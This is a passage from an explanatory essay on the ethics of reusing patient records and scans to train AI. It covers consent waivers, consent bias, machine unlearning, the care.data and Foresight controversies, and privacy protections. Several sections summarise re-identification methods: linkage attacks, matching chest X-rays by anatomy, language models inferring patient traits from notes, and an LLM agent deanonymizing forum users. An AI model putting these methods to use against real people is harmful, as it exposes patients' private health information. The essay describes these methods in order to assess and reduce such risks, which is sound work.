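| Rights and welfare | The waiver will not adversely affect them | No separate condition |
| Information afterwards | Subjects receive further pertinent information whenever appropriate | No separate condition for a waiver |

CIOMS requires a project to have important social value before consent can be waived. The Common Rule's waiver test doesn't, although the IRB must separately weigh risks against the importance of the knowledge. CIOMS also counts risk to the group, which matters in cases like that of the Havasupai, a Native American tribe whose members objected to what researchers had done with their blood samples. The Common Rule is stricter about identifiers. If the mammogram team could do its work with coded scans, it shouldn't get a waiver for named ones.

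Most of the argument is about the word "practicably". SACHRP, the former federal advisory committee, said in 2008 that convenience, cost or speed should not be the only grounds for calling consent impracticable. A better reason is that asking would undermine the study's validity, for instance by leaving out patients who died. The Belmont Report gives a similar warning about mere inconvenience to the investigator. With ten million records, though, cost alone can make asking impossible, and calling that an inconvenience seems a bit artificial.

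MIMIC-IV, a widely used database of hospital records from Boston, shows that one waiver of consent can cover new kinds of research. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) reports that the IRB of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center approved the collection and release of the records and waived consent. The study rebuilt two of its datasets from these records, and its analysts had to complete training and follow a data use agreement. No patient had agreed to research on AI agents, which hardly existed when many of the patients were in hospital.

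Waiving consent for an open-ended database is in effect broad consent that a committee gives on the patients' behalf. The committee judges the risk to be minimal before anyone knows what the uses will be. For de-identified intensive care records, the waiver may well be justified, since many of the patients were too ill to be asked. It would be easier to defend if the committee reviewed it when the kind of use changed.

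### Who agrees when researchers ask

The strongest scientific argument for an opt-out or a waiver is consent bias, the difference between the people who agree and everyone else. The Canadian Stroke Network found a large difference when it required consent for its national stroke registry. *Impracticability of Informed Consent in the Registry of the Canadian Stroke Network* (Tu, Willison and colleagues, 2004) reports that 39.3% of eligible patients took part in the first phase and 50.6% in the second. Of those who took part, 6.9% died in hospital, compared with 21.7% of those who did not.

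A model trained on the registry would have greatly underestimated how deadly strokes are. Many patients died or went home before a nurse could ask for their consent. This was a bigger problem than refusals, so a more persuasive consent form would not have helped much.

Kho, Duffett and colleagues (2009), in *Written informed consent and selection bias in observational studies using medical records*, reviewed 17 studies with 161,604 eligible patients, 66.9% of whom consented. Those who consented often differed from those who did not in age, sex, income or health, but the direction and size of the differences varied between studies, so analysts cannot apply a standard correction.

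De Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues (2023) compared opt-in with opt-out in a systematic review of 15 studies on reusing routine health data. The average consent rate in the opt-in studies was 84%, and people who agreed were more likely to be male, better educated and richer. One study tried both procedures, and 21% of people agreed under opt-in while 95.6% stayed in under opt-out. Most people apparently did nothing in either case, so the gap is unlikely to reflect a difference in what they wanted.

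UK Biobank asked healthy people to volunteer, and about 5.5% of the 9.2 million invited took part. Fry, Littlejohns and colleagues (2017) found that death rates among participants aged 70 to 74 were lower than in the general population, by 46.2% for men and 55.5% for women. *TWICE* reports that developers trained Delphi-2M, a model that predicts future illness, on data from 0.4 million of these volunteers. Such a model can still learn which diseases tend to follow others, but its estimates of how often diseases occur need checking against data from ordinary patients.

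But waiving consent does not make a dataset representative. *Foresight* (2022), which presents a model trained on hospital records, notes that these records over-represent people with several illnesses, because patients treated only by their family doctors never appear in them. A team requesting a waiver because of consent bias should estimate how large that bias would be and compare it with the bias already in the records. The case for a waiver was overwhelming in the Canadian registry, but it would be weak in a clinic where 95% of patients would consent.

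### Withdrawing from a trained model

Withdrawing from a drug trial means stopping the tablets, but withdrawing data from machine learning could mean removing the record from the archive, leaving it out of future training, or removing its influence on an existing model's parameters. Hospitals can do the first two fairly easily. UK Biobank lets volunteers ask for no further use of their data, but tells them it cannot remove the data from analyses already done.

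Retraining without the record removes its influence completely, but for a large model this may take weeks of computing. Machine unlearning is the search for methods that need less computing. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed dividing the training data into parts, or shards, training one model on each and combining their predictions. If the hospital splits its 200,000 mammograms into 20 shards, each model is trained on 10,000 scans. When one woman withdraws, the hospital retrains one model out of 20 without her scan, which then has no remaining influence.

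This guarantee is exact, but each model learns from fewer scans, so accuracy may drop. The method also saves less retraining as withdrawals accumulate. If 100 women withdraw and their scans are spread across the shards at random, the chance that any given shard contains none of their scans is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%, so the hospital would almost certainly have to retrain nearly everything. The developers must also have planned for sharding before training began.

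Approximate methods adjust a finished model's parameters to make it perform worse on the records to be forgotten while keeping its performance on the others. They are fast, but it is hard to tell whether the model has lost the information or only stopped showing it. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested language models that had supposedly been made to forget certain texts. With methods designed to preserve the models' usefulness, the models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they should have lost. Storing the parameters with less precision, a routine way to save memory, raised the figure to 83%.

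Those experiments used text, and a mammogram model may behave differently. For simple models, such as logistic regression, some methods can remove a person's data with mathematical guarantees. For a large neural network, retraining without the data remains the dependable choice. A hospital that uses an approximate procedure instead can't verify that it has kept a promise to "delete your data from our AI".

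Regulators have sometimes required a more drastic remedy. In 2022 the US Federal Trade Commission made WW, formerly Weight Watchers, destroy algorithms derived from data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without proper parental permission. But the order penalized WW for never having had that permission. No hospital would scrap a cancer model because one of the 200,000 women whose scans trained it later withdrew her permission, and respect for her probably doesn't require it, since one scan usually makes almost no difference to the model's parameters.

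A hospital can honestly explain most of the effects of withdrawing consent in three sentences on its consent form: "If you withdraw, we will stop using your scan in new work. We cannot remove it from models we have already trained. We will leave it out when we next retrain them, which we expect to do by [date]."

### care.data, 2013 to 2016

England has twice tested on a national scale whether legal authority can replace patients' permission. In 2013 NHS England announced care.data, a plan to extract coded records from every general practice each month and link them to hospital data. The records would cover diagnoses, prescriptions and referrals, and include each patient's NHS number, date of birth, postcode and sex for linking. The Health and Social Care Act 2012 allowed the Health and Social Care Information Centre to require this data from GPs, so patients did not have to consent, though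 they could opt out through their practice.

The case for the scheme was good. England already had national hospital data, but most care takes place in general practice, and researchers could not follow patients between general practice and hospital. An opt-out would also have avoided much of the consent bias just described.

In January 2014 NHS England sent a leaflet to about 26 million households. The leaflet did not use the name care.data or include an opt-out form. In a BBC poll that February, only 29% of adults recalled receiving it. The same month, newspapers reported that the Information Centre's predecessor had supplied hospital data on 47 million patients to a society of actuaries, who advise insurers. NHS England postponed the extraction, initially for six months, and later planned trials in a few areas.

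It then emerged that the Information Centre had not acted on the objections of about 700,000 patients who had also asked it not to pass on identifiable data from anywhere in the health service. The Information Commissioner required it to sign an undertaking in April 2016. In July, after Fiona Caldicott published a review of consent and opt-outs, the government closed the programme.

Carter, Laurie and Dixon-Woods (2015), in *The social licence for research*, argue that the scheme had legal authority but no social licence, meaning the public's acceptance that an activity is trustworthy. Patients expected GPs to keep their confidences, and the scheme changed the GP's role without persuading them that the change served the public good. This explains what happened better than a general dislike of research does, and surveys give more direct evidence of whether people dislike research. The scheme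 also plainly failed to meet CIOMS's conditions, because many patients did not know about it despite the leaflet, and some patients' objections were not processed.

The government tried again in 2021 with a similar GP data programme and again delayed it after protests. In *Pause in GP data sharing scheme must be used to ‘properly communicate’*, the Royal College of GPs welcomed the delay but said that better and more secure sharing for research was good in principle. The doctors objected mainly to how little patients had been told.

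### Foresight, 2023 to 2026

A separate collection of GP records had meanwhile gone ahead because of the pandemic. The health service collected the coded GP history of every patient in England who had not opted out through their practice, for COVID-19 purposes only, according to *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), a complaint to the Information Commissioner by the campaign group medConfidential. The group accepts that relaxed rules were reasonable in the emergency of 2020.

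From 2023, researchers at University College London and King's College London used these records, with hospital and other data, to train a national version of Foresight. The model learns to predict the next event in a patient's medical history, much as autocomplete predicts the next word. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* reports that the data covered 57 million people and over 10 billion events between November 2018 and December 2023. The researchers trained the model inside NHS England's secure data environment. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied computing power but had no access to the data or the model.

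The team announced the project on 7 May 2025. NIHR Maudsley BRC's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* (2025) described predicting hospitalisation, heart attacks and new diagnoses for patient groups across England. medConfidential later complained that the publicity barely mentioned COVID-19. The complaint is only partly fair, because the pilot's restriction to COVID-19 research was public, though much less prominent than the project's ambitions. The trade publication Digital Health reported the restriction at the launch, and a researcher's slides, *UK AI 2025* (2025), included it in a footnote.

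GPs' representatives said they had not known about this use of the data. The joint IT committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of GPs asked NHS England to stop processing the data and refer itself to the Information Commissioner. NHS England defended its "strict governance and controls" but agreed to pause the project while its data protection officer conducted a review, as Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns* reported. Nobody had reported a leak, so the immediate reason for the pause was doubt about whether the use fitted the purpose and the approval process.

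The approval process was unusual. The charity Health Data Research UK (HDR UK) ran an umbrella project on COVID-19 and heart disease through its BHF Data Science Centre, and an internal board approved individual projects within it. medConfidential found no sign in published minutes that Foresight had gone to NHS England's independent Advisory Group for Data or to the GPs' advisory group. In June 2025 NHS England ended this arrangement and sent HDR UK's pending projects to the Advisory Group, which did not support most of them at first. This is evidence that the internal screening was weak, but we can't infer from it how the Advisory Group would have judged Foresight.

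Patients had limited ways to opt out. Those who had told their GP practice not to share their records were excluded from the GP data, but the broader National Data Opt-out did not apply. Sources give different reasons for this. DESIblitz, a news site, reported that other opt-outs did not cover the model because the data were de-identified, and quoted NHS England as saying that data protection law did not apply to the data. medConfidential points to an exception for pandemic work, which it considers legitimate only if Foresight was pandemic work. Someone who had registered the national opt-out might reasonably have thought that it covered training an AI model.

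In August 2026 the researchers published a preprint. medConfidential quotes and attacks it in *The Adolescent Health Study*, which gives the number of patients as 55 million. According to the quoted passages, the team had trained several versions of the model, including one on the full training dataset, before losing access. They had generated predictions of direct and indirect COVID-19 outcomes and run first evaluations. They had not yet asked to export the aggregate results, which would have needed a disclosure check. They also wrote that realising the model's potential would require transparent governance, public engagement and evaluation in real clinical settings.

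medConfidential draws two main criticisms from this. One is that the publicity of 2025 praised a model with no results that anybody outside the environment had checked. This is a strong point, because NHS England's own page says that Foresight "demonstrates significant potential benefits" while also describing it as still in development. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) asks the team to produce checked outputs or explain what the claims rested on. An announcement may fairly describe hopes, but it should not describe them as things a model has demonstrated.

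The other criticism is that HDR UK decided for itself how to use the data. According to medConfidential, HDR UK replied that NHS England made the decisions and that Foresight was a COVID-19 project. medConfidential also reports that the Information Commissioner accepted that HDR UK was not the data controller, the body legally responsible for deciding how and why to use the data. medConfidential thinks the preprint contradicts this, because it directs people who want access to an HDR UK address and credits one author with coordinating approvals. Neither detail proves much, since an organisation can handle enquiries without making the decisions. The written procedure, under which HDR UK's board approved or rejected projects, is better evidence. In its case study, NHS England describes the approvals as rigorous and says that members of the public took part.

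Whether training Foresight was COVID-19 research is harder to settle. The defence is that the pandemic affected heart disease, cancer care and much else, so a model of its indirect effects needs a wide range of records. This is reasonable, but the same case study lists expanding "beyond COVID-19-related research" among the team's aims. A model of 40,000 kinds of medical event is useful for nearly any purpose, and patients who had heard that their GP records were for the pandemic would probably not have expected such a model. An independent group could have considered this question in 2023, when the answer might have changed the project.

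In 2026 a new government direction allowed wider reuse of the pandemic GP data, according to medConfidential, but the project remained paused. The direction may settle what researchers can lawfully do from now on, but it can't determine what patients were entitled to expect when the health service collected their records.

### What respect requires when nobody asks

Therese Lysaught (2004), a theologian, argued in *Respect: Or, How Respect for Persons Became Respect for Autonomy* that bioethics had gradually reduced the Belmont principle of respect for persons to one of its parts, respect for autonomy. In practice, people often reduce it further, to a consent form. If respect requires only consent, a committee that waives consent has nothing more to consider under this principle.

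The Commission bears some of the responsibility, because it gave respect for persons a single application, informed consent. But its account of the principle is wider. It counted withholding information as a form of disrespect, separate from overriding a choice, and said that investigators should always answer direct questions about the research truthfully. It also wanted investigators to honour the objections of people who cannot give valid consent, such as patients with severe mental disability, unless the research offers a therapy unavailable elsewhere. If those objections count, it is hard to see why patients' objections should stop counting when consent is impossible because there are ten million of them.

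So Lysaught's complaint seems right about how people use the principle but only partly right about the Belmont Report itself. Respect can still require a hospital to tell patients what it does with their data, to honour the objections it already has on record, and to keep to the purpose it announced or say publicly that the purpose has changed. Foresight's defenders could point to a lawful basis, and the records never left the secure environment, but the GPs were troubled that nobody had told them or their patients.

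medConfidential proposes that the NHS App list every project that uses a patient's data, so that she could check whenever she liked. One objection is that notices do little good. Most people did not remember the care.data leaflet, and telling someone about a use she cannot refuse may only annoy her. But a leaflet sent once to every household is about the worst way to give notice. The list would cost money to build, and many people would never open it. Those who did could ask questions, and researchers would know in advance that somebody might.

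The Common Rule already lets an IRB require this, through the condition that subjects receive further information "whenever appropriate". An IRB that waives consent for the mammogram project could ask the hospital to post a plain description of the model, name any company involved, and leave out women who have already said they don't want their scans used for research. The hospital wouldn't have to trace women who moved away years ago, and the team would lose very few scans.

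## Estimating the risk that people are identified

A committee can waive consent only if it judges the risk to patients to be minimal. When records and scans are reused, the main danger is that someone identifies a patient from the data and learns something the patient wanted to keep private, since reuse exposes nobody to a new drug or an operation. The Belmont Report covers this danger in its first rule of beneficence, "do not harm".

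The Belmont Report says that reviewers should separate the chance of a harm from its severity, make their method explicit, and check investigators' estimates against known facts or other studies. A committee can't do this check if an investigator writes only that "the risk of re-identification is low."

### How bad it could be, and who would try

The harm from being identified depends mostly on what the record contains. A normal mammogram reveals little except that a woman went for screening, whereas someone could lose a job or a marriage over a psychiatric note or an HIV result. Tom and colleagues mention effects on employment and insurance, as well as hackers obtaining Social Security numbers. US law forbids employers and health insurers to use genetic information against people, but the ban does not cover life insurers.

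In 2020, an extortionist in Finland who had the stolen therapy notes of about 33,000 patients of Vastaamo, a psychotherapy company, emailed patients individually and demanded money to keep their notes private. The case shows how severe the harm can be, but it can't be used to estimate how often anyone identifies patients from de-identified data, because the notes still had names on them.

The risk that people are identified depends first on whether anybody tries to identify them. In *Privacy, ethics, and data access*, Lundberg, Narayanan and colleagues (2018) describe how they prepared to share a survey of about 5,000 American families with hundreds of researchers, who would compete to predict how the children's lives turned out. They listed the people who might attack the data: a privacy researcher, a nosy neighbour, a troll, a journalist and a cheat. A hospital could draw up a similar list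 in an afternoon. The neighbour has little skill but already knows a patient's age and the week she was in hospital. The privacy researcher is more skilled but isn't interested in any particular patient.

Lundberg and colleagues also noticed that data covering many parts of a person's life raise both the probability that the person is identified and the severity of the harm, because an attacker has more facts to match and more to discover after a match. The same is true of hospital records linked to scans, prescriptions and GP notes.

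### What counts as de-identified

HIPAA gives American hospitals two ways to de-identify data, and HHS explains both in its guidance. Under the first, called Safe Harbor, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier relating to the patient and to the patient's relatives, employers and household members. These include names, phone numbers, record numbers, full-face photographs and every part of a date except the year. Ages above 89 become "90 or older". The hospital may keep the first three digits of a ZIP code only if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. It must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone.

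A health record might describe a woman born on 14 March 1961 who lives in ZIP code 10027 and had a mammogram on 3 June 2019. After Safe Harbor de-identification, it describes a woman born in 1961 who lives in an area whose ZIP codes start with 100 and had a mammogram in 2019. Her diagnosis stays in the record even if it is very rare, because diagnoses are not on the list of identifiers to be removed.

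The second route is expert determination. Someone with suitable statistical knowledge must find and document that the risk of an anticipated recipient identifying anyone is "very small", even if the recipient combines the data with other reasonably available information. HHS does not set a number for "very small" or require the expert to have a particular degree. The finding can depend on where the data go. HHS notes that voter registers are free in North Carolina but cost more than $15,000 in Wisconsin, so the same file may be riskier in North Carolina. Some experts put an expiry date on their findings because technology and public data change, though HIPAA does not require one.

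HHS acknowledges that both of HIPAA's de-identification methods leave a very small but "not zero" risk that people are identified, yet HIPAA places no limits on the data once they are de-identified.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation treats data as anonymous only if nobody could identify the person by means "reasonably likely to be used", taking into account cost, time and the available technology. It has no list of identifiers. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held, in *EDPS v SRB*, that coded data can be personal data for the organisation that holds the key but not for a recipient with no realistic way of identifying anyone.

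This test is closer to expert determination than to Safe Harbor, because it too depends on what a particular recipient could do. A dataset that was anonymous in 2015 may become personal data again once matching becomes easy, whereas a Safe Harbor file usually remains compliant as long as the list stays the same. An American hospital that works through the list can be fairly sure that it has complied with the law, while a European hospital has to make a judgment that a regulator may later disagree with.

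### Hiding one patient among k

A common way to reduce the risk is to make records less precise until several look alike. Suppose a hospital wants to publish six biopsy results, and a man knows that his 54-year-old neighbour, who lives in ZIP code 10026, is among the patients.

| Age and ZIP code in the hospital's file | Age and ZIP code as published | Biopsy result |
|---|---|---|
| 52, 10025 | 50–59, 1002* | Cancer |
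| 54, 10026 | 50–59, 1002* | No cancer |
| 57, 10027 | 50–59, 1002* | No cancer |
| 61, 10031 | 60–69, 1003* | Cancer |
| 66, 10032 | 60–69, 1003* | Cancer |
| 68, 10033 | 60–69, 1003* | Cancer |

If the file gave exact ages and ZIP codes, someone who knew a woman's age and ZIP code could find her row at once. The published version gives these details less precisely, so three rows fit her and he has a 1 in 3 chance of picking the right one. Statisticians call a file *k*-anonymous if every record shares its identifying details with at least *k* − 1 others, which limits the chance of picking out a given person to 1/*k*. This file has *k* = 3. At *k* = 11, the chance would be about 9%.

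The last three rows show a weakness. If the man knows that a 66-year-old woman from ZIP code 10032 is in the file, he can't tell which row is hers, but everyone in her group had cancer, so he learns that she did too. Outside knowledge also weakens the protection. If the 57-year-old has told him that her result was clear, only two rows could belong to the 54-year-old.

Making details less precise can protect people very well when their records contain few details. HHS cites estimates that the combination of full birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code is unique for more than half of US residents, while the combination of year of birth, sex and three-digit ZIP code is unique for only about 0.04%. Reducing precision works badly for the long records that machine learning needs. A patient with 40 dated laboratory results probably matches nobody else in the hospital, and making her record match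 ten others would remove detail from the results that the model is supposed to learn from.

### From voter rolls to X-rays

The best-known attack dates from the 1990s. Massachusetts had released hospital data on its state employees without their names. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, bought the Cambridge voter roll for $20 and compared the two files. Six voters shared the birth date of the governor, William Weld. Three were men, and only one lived in Weld's ZIP code, so Sweeney could pick out his medical record. *Paradox of De-identification* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) states that this work directly influenced the Safe Harbor rules.

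A linkage attack needs data that single a person out, a second source that includes names, and a way to match the two. Many alarming statistics concern only the first condition. In 2019 Luc Rocher, Julien Hendrickx and Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye built a statistical model that estimates how likely a match is to be correct, even when the attacker has only a sample of the population. They calculated that 15 demographic attributes would be enough to correctly re-identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset. The blogger zachevans, in *Anonymous Until It Isn't*, thinks the whole economic logic of de-identified health data assumes that such attributes are not enough to re-identify people.

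Rocher and colleagues refuted a common defence, that an attacker can never be sure of a match because someone outside the sample might fit equally well. But the attacker must already know all 15 attributes used in the study, and the dataset must contain them. A Safe Harbor file omits the exact birth date and most of the ZIP code, which provide much of the information needed to single a person out.

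In a 2011 systematic review, Khaled El Emam and colleagues found 14 actual attacks, which re-identified about a quarter of the records on average. However, only one of these attacks was on health data de-identified to an existing standard, and it succeeded for about 0.013% of the records, or roughly 2 in 15,000. The standards worked much better than the headlines suggested, at least for data in tables and against the methods of that time.

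Scans are harder to protect because the body can serve as an identifier. In *Deep learning-based patient re-identification is able to exploit the biometric nature*, Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to judge whether two chest X-rays showed the same person. They used a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients. On 100,000 test pairs, half of them true matches, the network was right 95.55% of the time. It relied most on the shape of the lungs and ribs. A version of the network still recognised 86% of matching pairs taken twelve years apart.

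The accuracy figure overstates what an attacker could do with pairwise matching alone. The network wrongly matched 889 of the 50,000 pairs that showed different people, or 1.8%. At that rate, comparing one X-ray with the whole collection would produce about 2,000 false matches. But the team also had a network rank images by similarity, and the top-ranked image belonged to the right patient 99.6% of the time. On collections the network had not trained on, this figure was up to 94.4%. An attacker would therefore look only at the top of the list, but would not know whether the patient was in the collection.

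The attacker also needs an X-ray with a name attached. Most strangers don't have one, but another hospital, an insurer or a former partner might. One collection from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand combines 19,237 chest X-rays with the radiologists' written reports, and its filenames show which images come from the same patient, so one match could expose a series of reports. Deleting names from file headers doesn't prevent such a match. Later work has repeated the result elsewhere. RSNA's *UK Multi-hospital Longitudinal Chest Radiograph Dataset for Patient Reidentification (2006–2019)* describes strong performance from image content alone, with further tests on three public American collections.

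Simple mistakes can expose patients too. Packhäuser and colleagues recall that in 2017 Google was two days from publishing 100,000 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) when the NIH warned that the images still contained personal information. Google cancelled the release.

Ethics committees also worry that a radiologist who opens a research file might recognise a patient. Fink, Römer and colleagues tested this in *Radiologists’ memory as a data protection risk* (2026), under conditions that made remembering easy. Radiologists read ten chest X-rays labelled with invented names, without knowing that a memory test would follow. At least a day later they saw twelve more, half of them new images of patients from the first session. The 33 radiologists in the main analysis said they remembered the patient in 139 of 396 cases, but in 40 of those they had never seen the patient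 before. They correctly recalled an identifying detail in only five cases (1.3%), and in three of the five it was the patient's position in the sequence, not the name.

A radiologist may remember a real patient, especially a famous one or a colleague, better than an invented name on a screen. Even so, the result is good evidence that committees should not block a project just because radiologists will see the images. Software that identifies people by comparing images of their ribs is a much more serious threat than a radiologist's memory.

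### Language models and clinical notes

One problem with clinical notes is finding the identifiers, because a name can appear anywhere in the text. Hospitals use software for this, but it can perform much worse in a new setting. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a neural network trained on one set of notes that found only 39% of the names in another set, where older dictionary-based tools found 97%. A committee should therefore ask how well the software worked on a sample of the hospital's own notes, since its published score may come from a very different setting.

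The second problem remains even if the software finds every name. Jiang and colleagues applied Philter, a widely used program for removing identifiers, to 222,949 notes on 170,283 patients at NYU Langone, a New York hospital. They then trained a language model to predict six facts from the remaining text: the patient's sex, borough and type of insurance, whether the patient lived in a richer or poorer area, and the year and month of the note. The model predicted sex correctly more than 99.7% of the time. The researchers used the predictions to narrow a list of patients, then randomly picked one of those remaining.

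This attack picked the right patient for at most 0.34% of notes, or about 1 in 290. Always guessing the most common value for each fact would have picked the right patient for at most 0.0091%. In a separate test, the model guessed the borough somewhat better than chance from the diagnosis alone. Better name-finding software cannot fix this, because the diagnosis is the reason researchers want the notes.

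The real risk could be lower than 0.34%, because the researchers assumed that the attacker had a complete list of the hospital's patients, which few outsiders could get. It could also be higher, because their model was very small by current standards and a real attacker would search social media instead of picking at random from the shortlist. The attacker in the study couldn't tell the one correct name from the 290 or so wrong ones. That makes mass exposure less likely, but being linked to a stranger's diagnosis could still harm someone. Jiang and colleagues calculate that the same rate would expose more than 800,000 people if applied to every city dweller in the United States, but this figure is best taken as an illustration because it assumes that an attacker has a note on every one of them.

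Rates were higher in other tests. In an experiment with notes from Weill Cornell Medicine, a language model linked 9% of notes to the right patient after the most effective of three de-identification tools had masked every identifier it detected.

Language models also make attacks cheaper. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) collected the profiles of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had publicly linked their accounts to their real names. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, then gave a summary of each profile to a language-model agent that could search the web. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 incorrectly, at $1 to $4 per profile. It also identified an estimated 9 of 33 scientists from partly redacted interviews.

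None of these people were patients, and Lermen and colleagues point out that people who link their accounts to their names are easier to find than most. But the experiment weakens the common argument that a risk is low because nobody would spend hours trying to identify one person from scraps of text. A discharge letter that mentions a patient's job, her home town and a crash on a particular road contains much the same kind of clues as a forum profile, and an agent can now follow them up for a few dollars.

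A committee can combine these figures into a rough estimate. Suppose a hospital wants to share notes on 200,000 patients, and the committee puts the chance of a serious attack over ten years at 5%. If an attack would name 0.34% of patients correctly, it would expose 680 people. Multiplying by 5% gives an expected 34, but that average is misleading because most likely nobody will be exposed, and if an attack does happen, several hundred people will be. Both percentages are partly guesses, and writing them down lets others challenge them. The hospital could lower the risk by removing more from the notes or by keeping them somewhere an attacker is less likely to reach. A low risk may be worth accepting for the sake of the research, and *Global healthcare fairness* calls for more data sharing.

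### What a trained model gives away

A hospital may share only the trained model instead of the records. This is much safer, but the model's parameters can retain traces of individual patients. Tom and colleagues explain that a large model trained on relatively few examples can overfit, fitting the details of those examples instead of general patterns. Researchers call this memorisation. With the right prompt, a model that generates text may reproduce a sentence from a patient's notes. Attackers have also trained a second model to reconstruct images from the first model's training data, a technique called model inversion.

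An attacker using membership inference tries only to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Models usually have lower loss on records they were trained on. If a mammogram model gives a probability of 0.999 for one woman's cancer and about 0.93 for similar cancers, her scan may well have been in the training set. The attacker already has her scan and learns only that the hospital used it. That hardly matters for a general screening model, but it reveals her HIV diagnosis if every patient in the training data attended an HIV clinic.

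Reza Shokri and colleagues showed in 2017 that membership inference can work on health data. They trained models on hospital discharge records from Texas and could tell whether a record had been in the training data with more than 70% accuracy, compared with 50% for random guessing. The attack used only the models' outputs.

Attempts to extract facts about patients have had less success. In 2021 Eric Lehman and colleagues put invented names back into de-identified intensive care notes, trained the language model BERT on them, and tried to recover which patient had which condition. Simple methods of questioning the model did not recover anything meaningful, though the team warned that more sophisticated attacks might. Models that write whole passages offer an attacker more opportunities than BERT, which fills in missing words.

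In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025), Sana Tonekaboni and colleagues studied models trained on structured health records. They gave a model increasing amounts of a patient's history and checked whether it returned sensitive facts about that patient or only guessed well from similar patients. Leakage increased with the amount the attacker already knew. This is reassuring for most patients, since someone who already has a dozen of their dated test results has little need to attack a model, but less so for people with unusual conditions, because an attacker may need fewer facts to single them out.

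A test for leakage should distinguish memorising from guessing. If a model predicts diabetes for a patient who takes insulin, it has not revealed a secret from her record. A good test compares the model with one trained without her data, and counts a correct prediction as leakage only if the second model gets it wrong.

In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board said that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting those data, or of obtaining them through queries, is insignificant. A developer who wants to publish a model's parameters therefore needs evidence from attacks that try to recover the data, even if the training data contain no names.

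### Differential privacy

The protections so far depend on guessing what an attacker knows. Differential privacy avoids this by limiting how much any one person's data can affect the result. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one includes a particular patient. A training procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

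and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. In words, adding or removing one patient can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection.

Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 1% chance that a woman's scan was in the training data. The odds are 1 to 99, or about 0.0101. At ε = 1, seeing the model can multiply those odds by at most e (about 2.72), raising them to about 0.0275, which is a probability of about 2.7%. This limit holds however clever the attacker is and whatever else they know.

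Differentially private training limits how much any one patient's record can change the model's parameters at each step, then adds random noise. Each step uses some of the privacy budget (ε), so longer training requires either a larger ε or more noise.

The noise makes the model less accurate. Soroosh Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues (2024) measured the loss on 193,311 chest X-rays. Ordinary training gave an average AUROC of 0.90, where AUROC is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. Private training with ε = 7.89 gave 0.87. That loss may be acceptable, but the formal guarantee is weak. At this ε, the attacker's belief could rise from 1% to about 96%. Real attacks normally fall far short of this worst case, so the noise may still protect patients well. But a committee that is told only that a model is "differentially private" should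 ask for the value of ε.

Adding noise can reduce accuracy more for small groups. A standard method for publishing a group's cancer count with ε = 1 adds noise that changes the count by about 1 on average. An error of 1 is trivial if 60 women out of 10,000 have cancer, but it is half the true figure if 2 out of 20 do. Model training works differently but has the same problem, because the noise needed to hide one patient also hides much of what the model could have learned from a group of 20.

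The X-ray study found that private training added little disadvantage by age or sex, but there was some indication that it worsened performance more for difficult diagnoses and certain subgroups. Vinith Suriyakumar and colleagues (2021), who predicted deaths in intensive care and classified X-rays, found steeper losses of accuracy and a disproportionate influence of large demographic groups on the private models' predictions. Dataset size may explain part of the difference in overall accuracy. A committee could reasonably ask the mammogram team to train the model with and without privacy noise and report how many cancers each version misses in each ethnic group. If the noise protects women from an unlikely attack but makes the model miss more cancers among Black women, beneficence may be a reason to use less noise and control more tightly who can use the model.

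### Federated learning and synthetic data

Federated learning keeps the records where they are. Each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own patients and sends the changed parameters to a coordinator, which averages them and returns the result for another round of training. The loss of accuracy can be very small. Micah Sheller and colleagues (2020) trained a model to outline brain tumours across ten institutions this way, and it reached 99% of the quality of a model trained on pooled data.

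Federated learning removes the need for a central copy of the records, which helps greatly if the main fear is theft. But the parameter updates may still reveal something about the patients. Tom and colleagues note that researchers have overcome the privacy protections of federated systems, even those that used differential privacy. They also worry that only wealthy institutions will be able to build such systems. The method protects only the transfer of data, so the finished model needs the same leakage tests as any other.

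A hospital can train a model to generate artificial records or images that resemble the real ones, and share this synthetic data instead. Tom and colleagues explain that images too close to the originals may reveal patients' identities, but if the images are too different, a diagnostic model trained on them will perform worse on real patients. An artificial photograph of a retina, for example, should not reproduce the pattern of blood vessels in a real patient's eye.

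Image generators can reproduce many of the images they were trained on. Salman Ul Hassan Dar and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models, a common type of image generator, on CT, MRI and X-ray images, then looked for generated images that were near copies of real ones. On average, the models had memorised about 37% of the patients' images, and about 69% of the generated images were copies. Sharing the synthetic scans would have meant sharing many of the real ones. Results will vary with dataset size and training length, so each generator needs its own test.

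Adding differential privacy to the generator limits the copying but, as before, makes the data less accurate for rare cases. A generator with enough noise to hide a woman with an unusual tumour will probably not produce that tumour at all. Synthetic data are therefore most useful for work where the details don't matter much. The mammogram team could write and debug its software on synthetic scans for several months and use the real ones only for the final training and testing.

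## Judging whether the public will benefit

Removing detail from notes, adding noise to a model or refusing access makes research worse or stops it. The Belmont rule to maximize benefits therefore also requires a committee to judge what the public would lose. If a committee turns down a good model for detecting cancer because of a tiny privacy risk, some women's cancers will be found later. These women can't complain, because they will never know that the committee's decision delayed their diagnosis.

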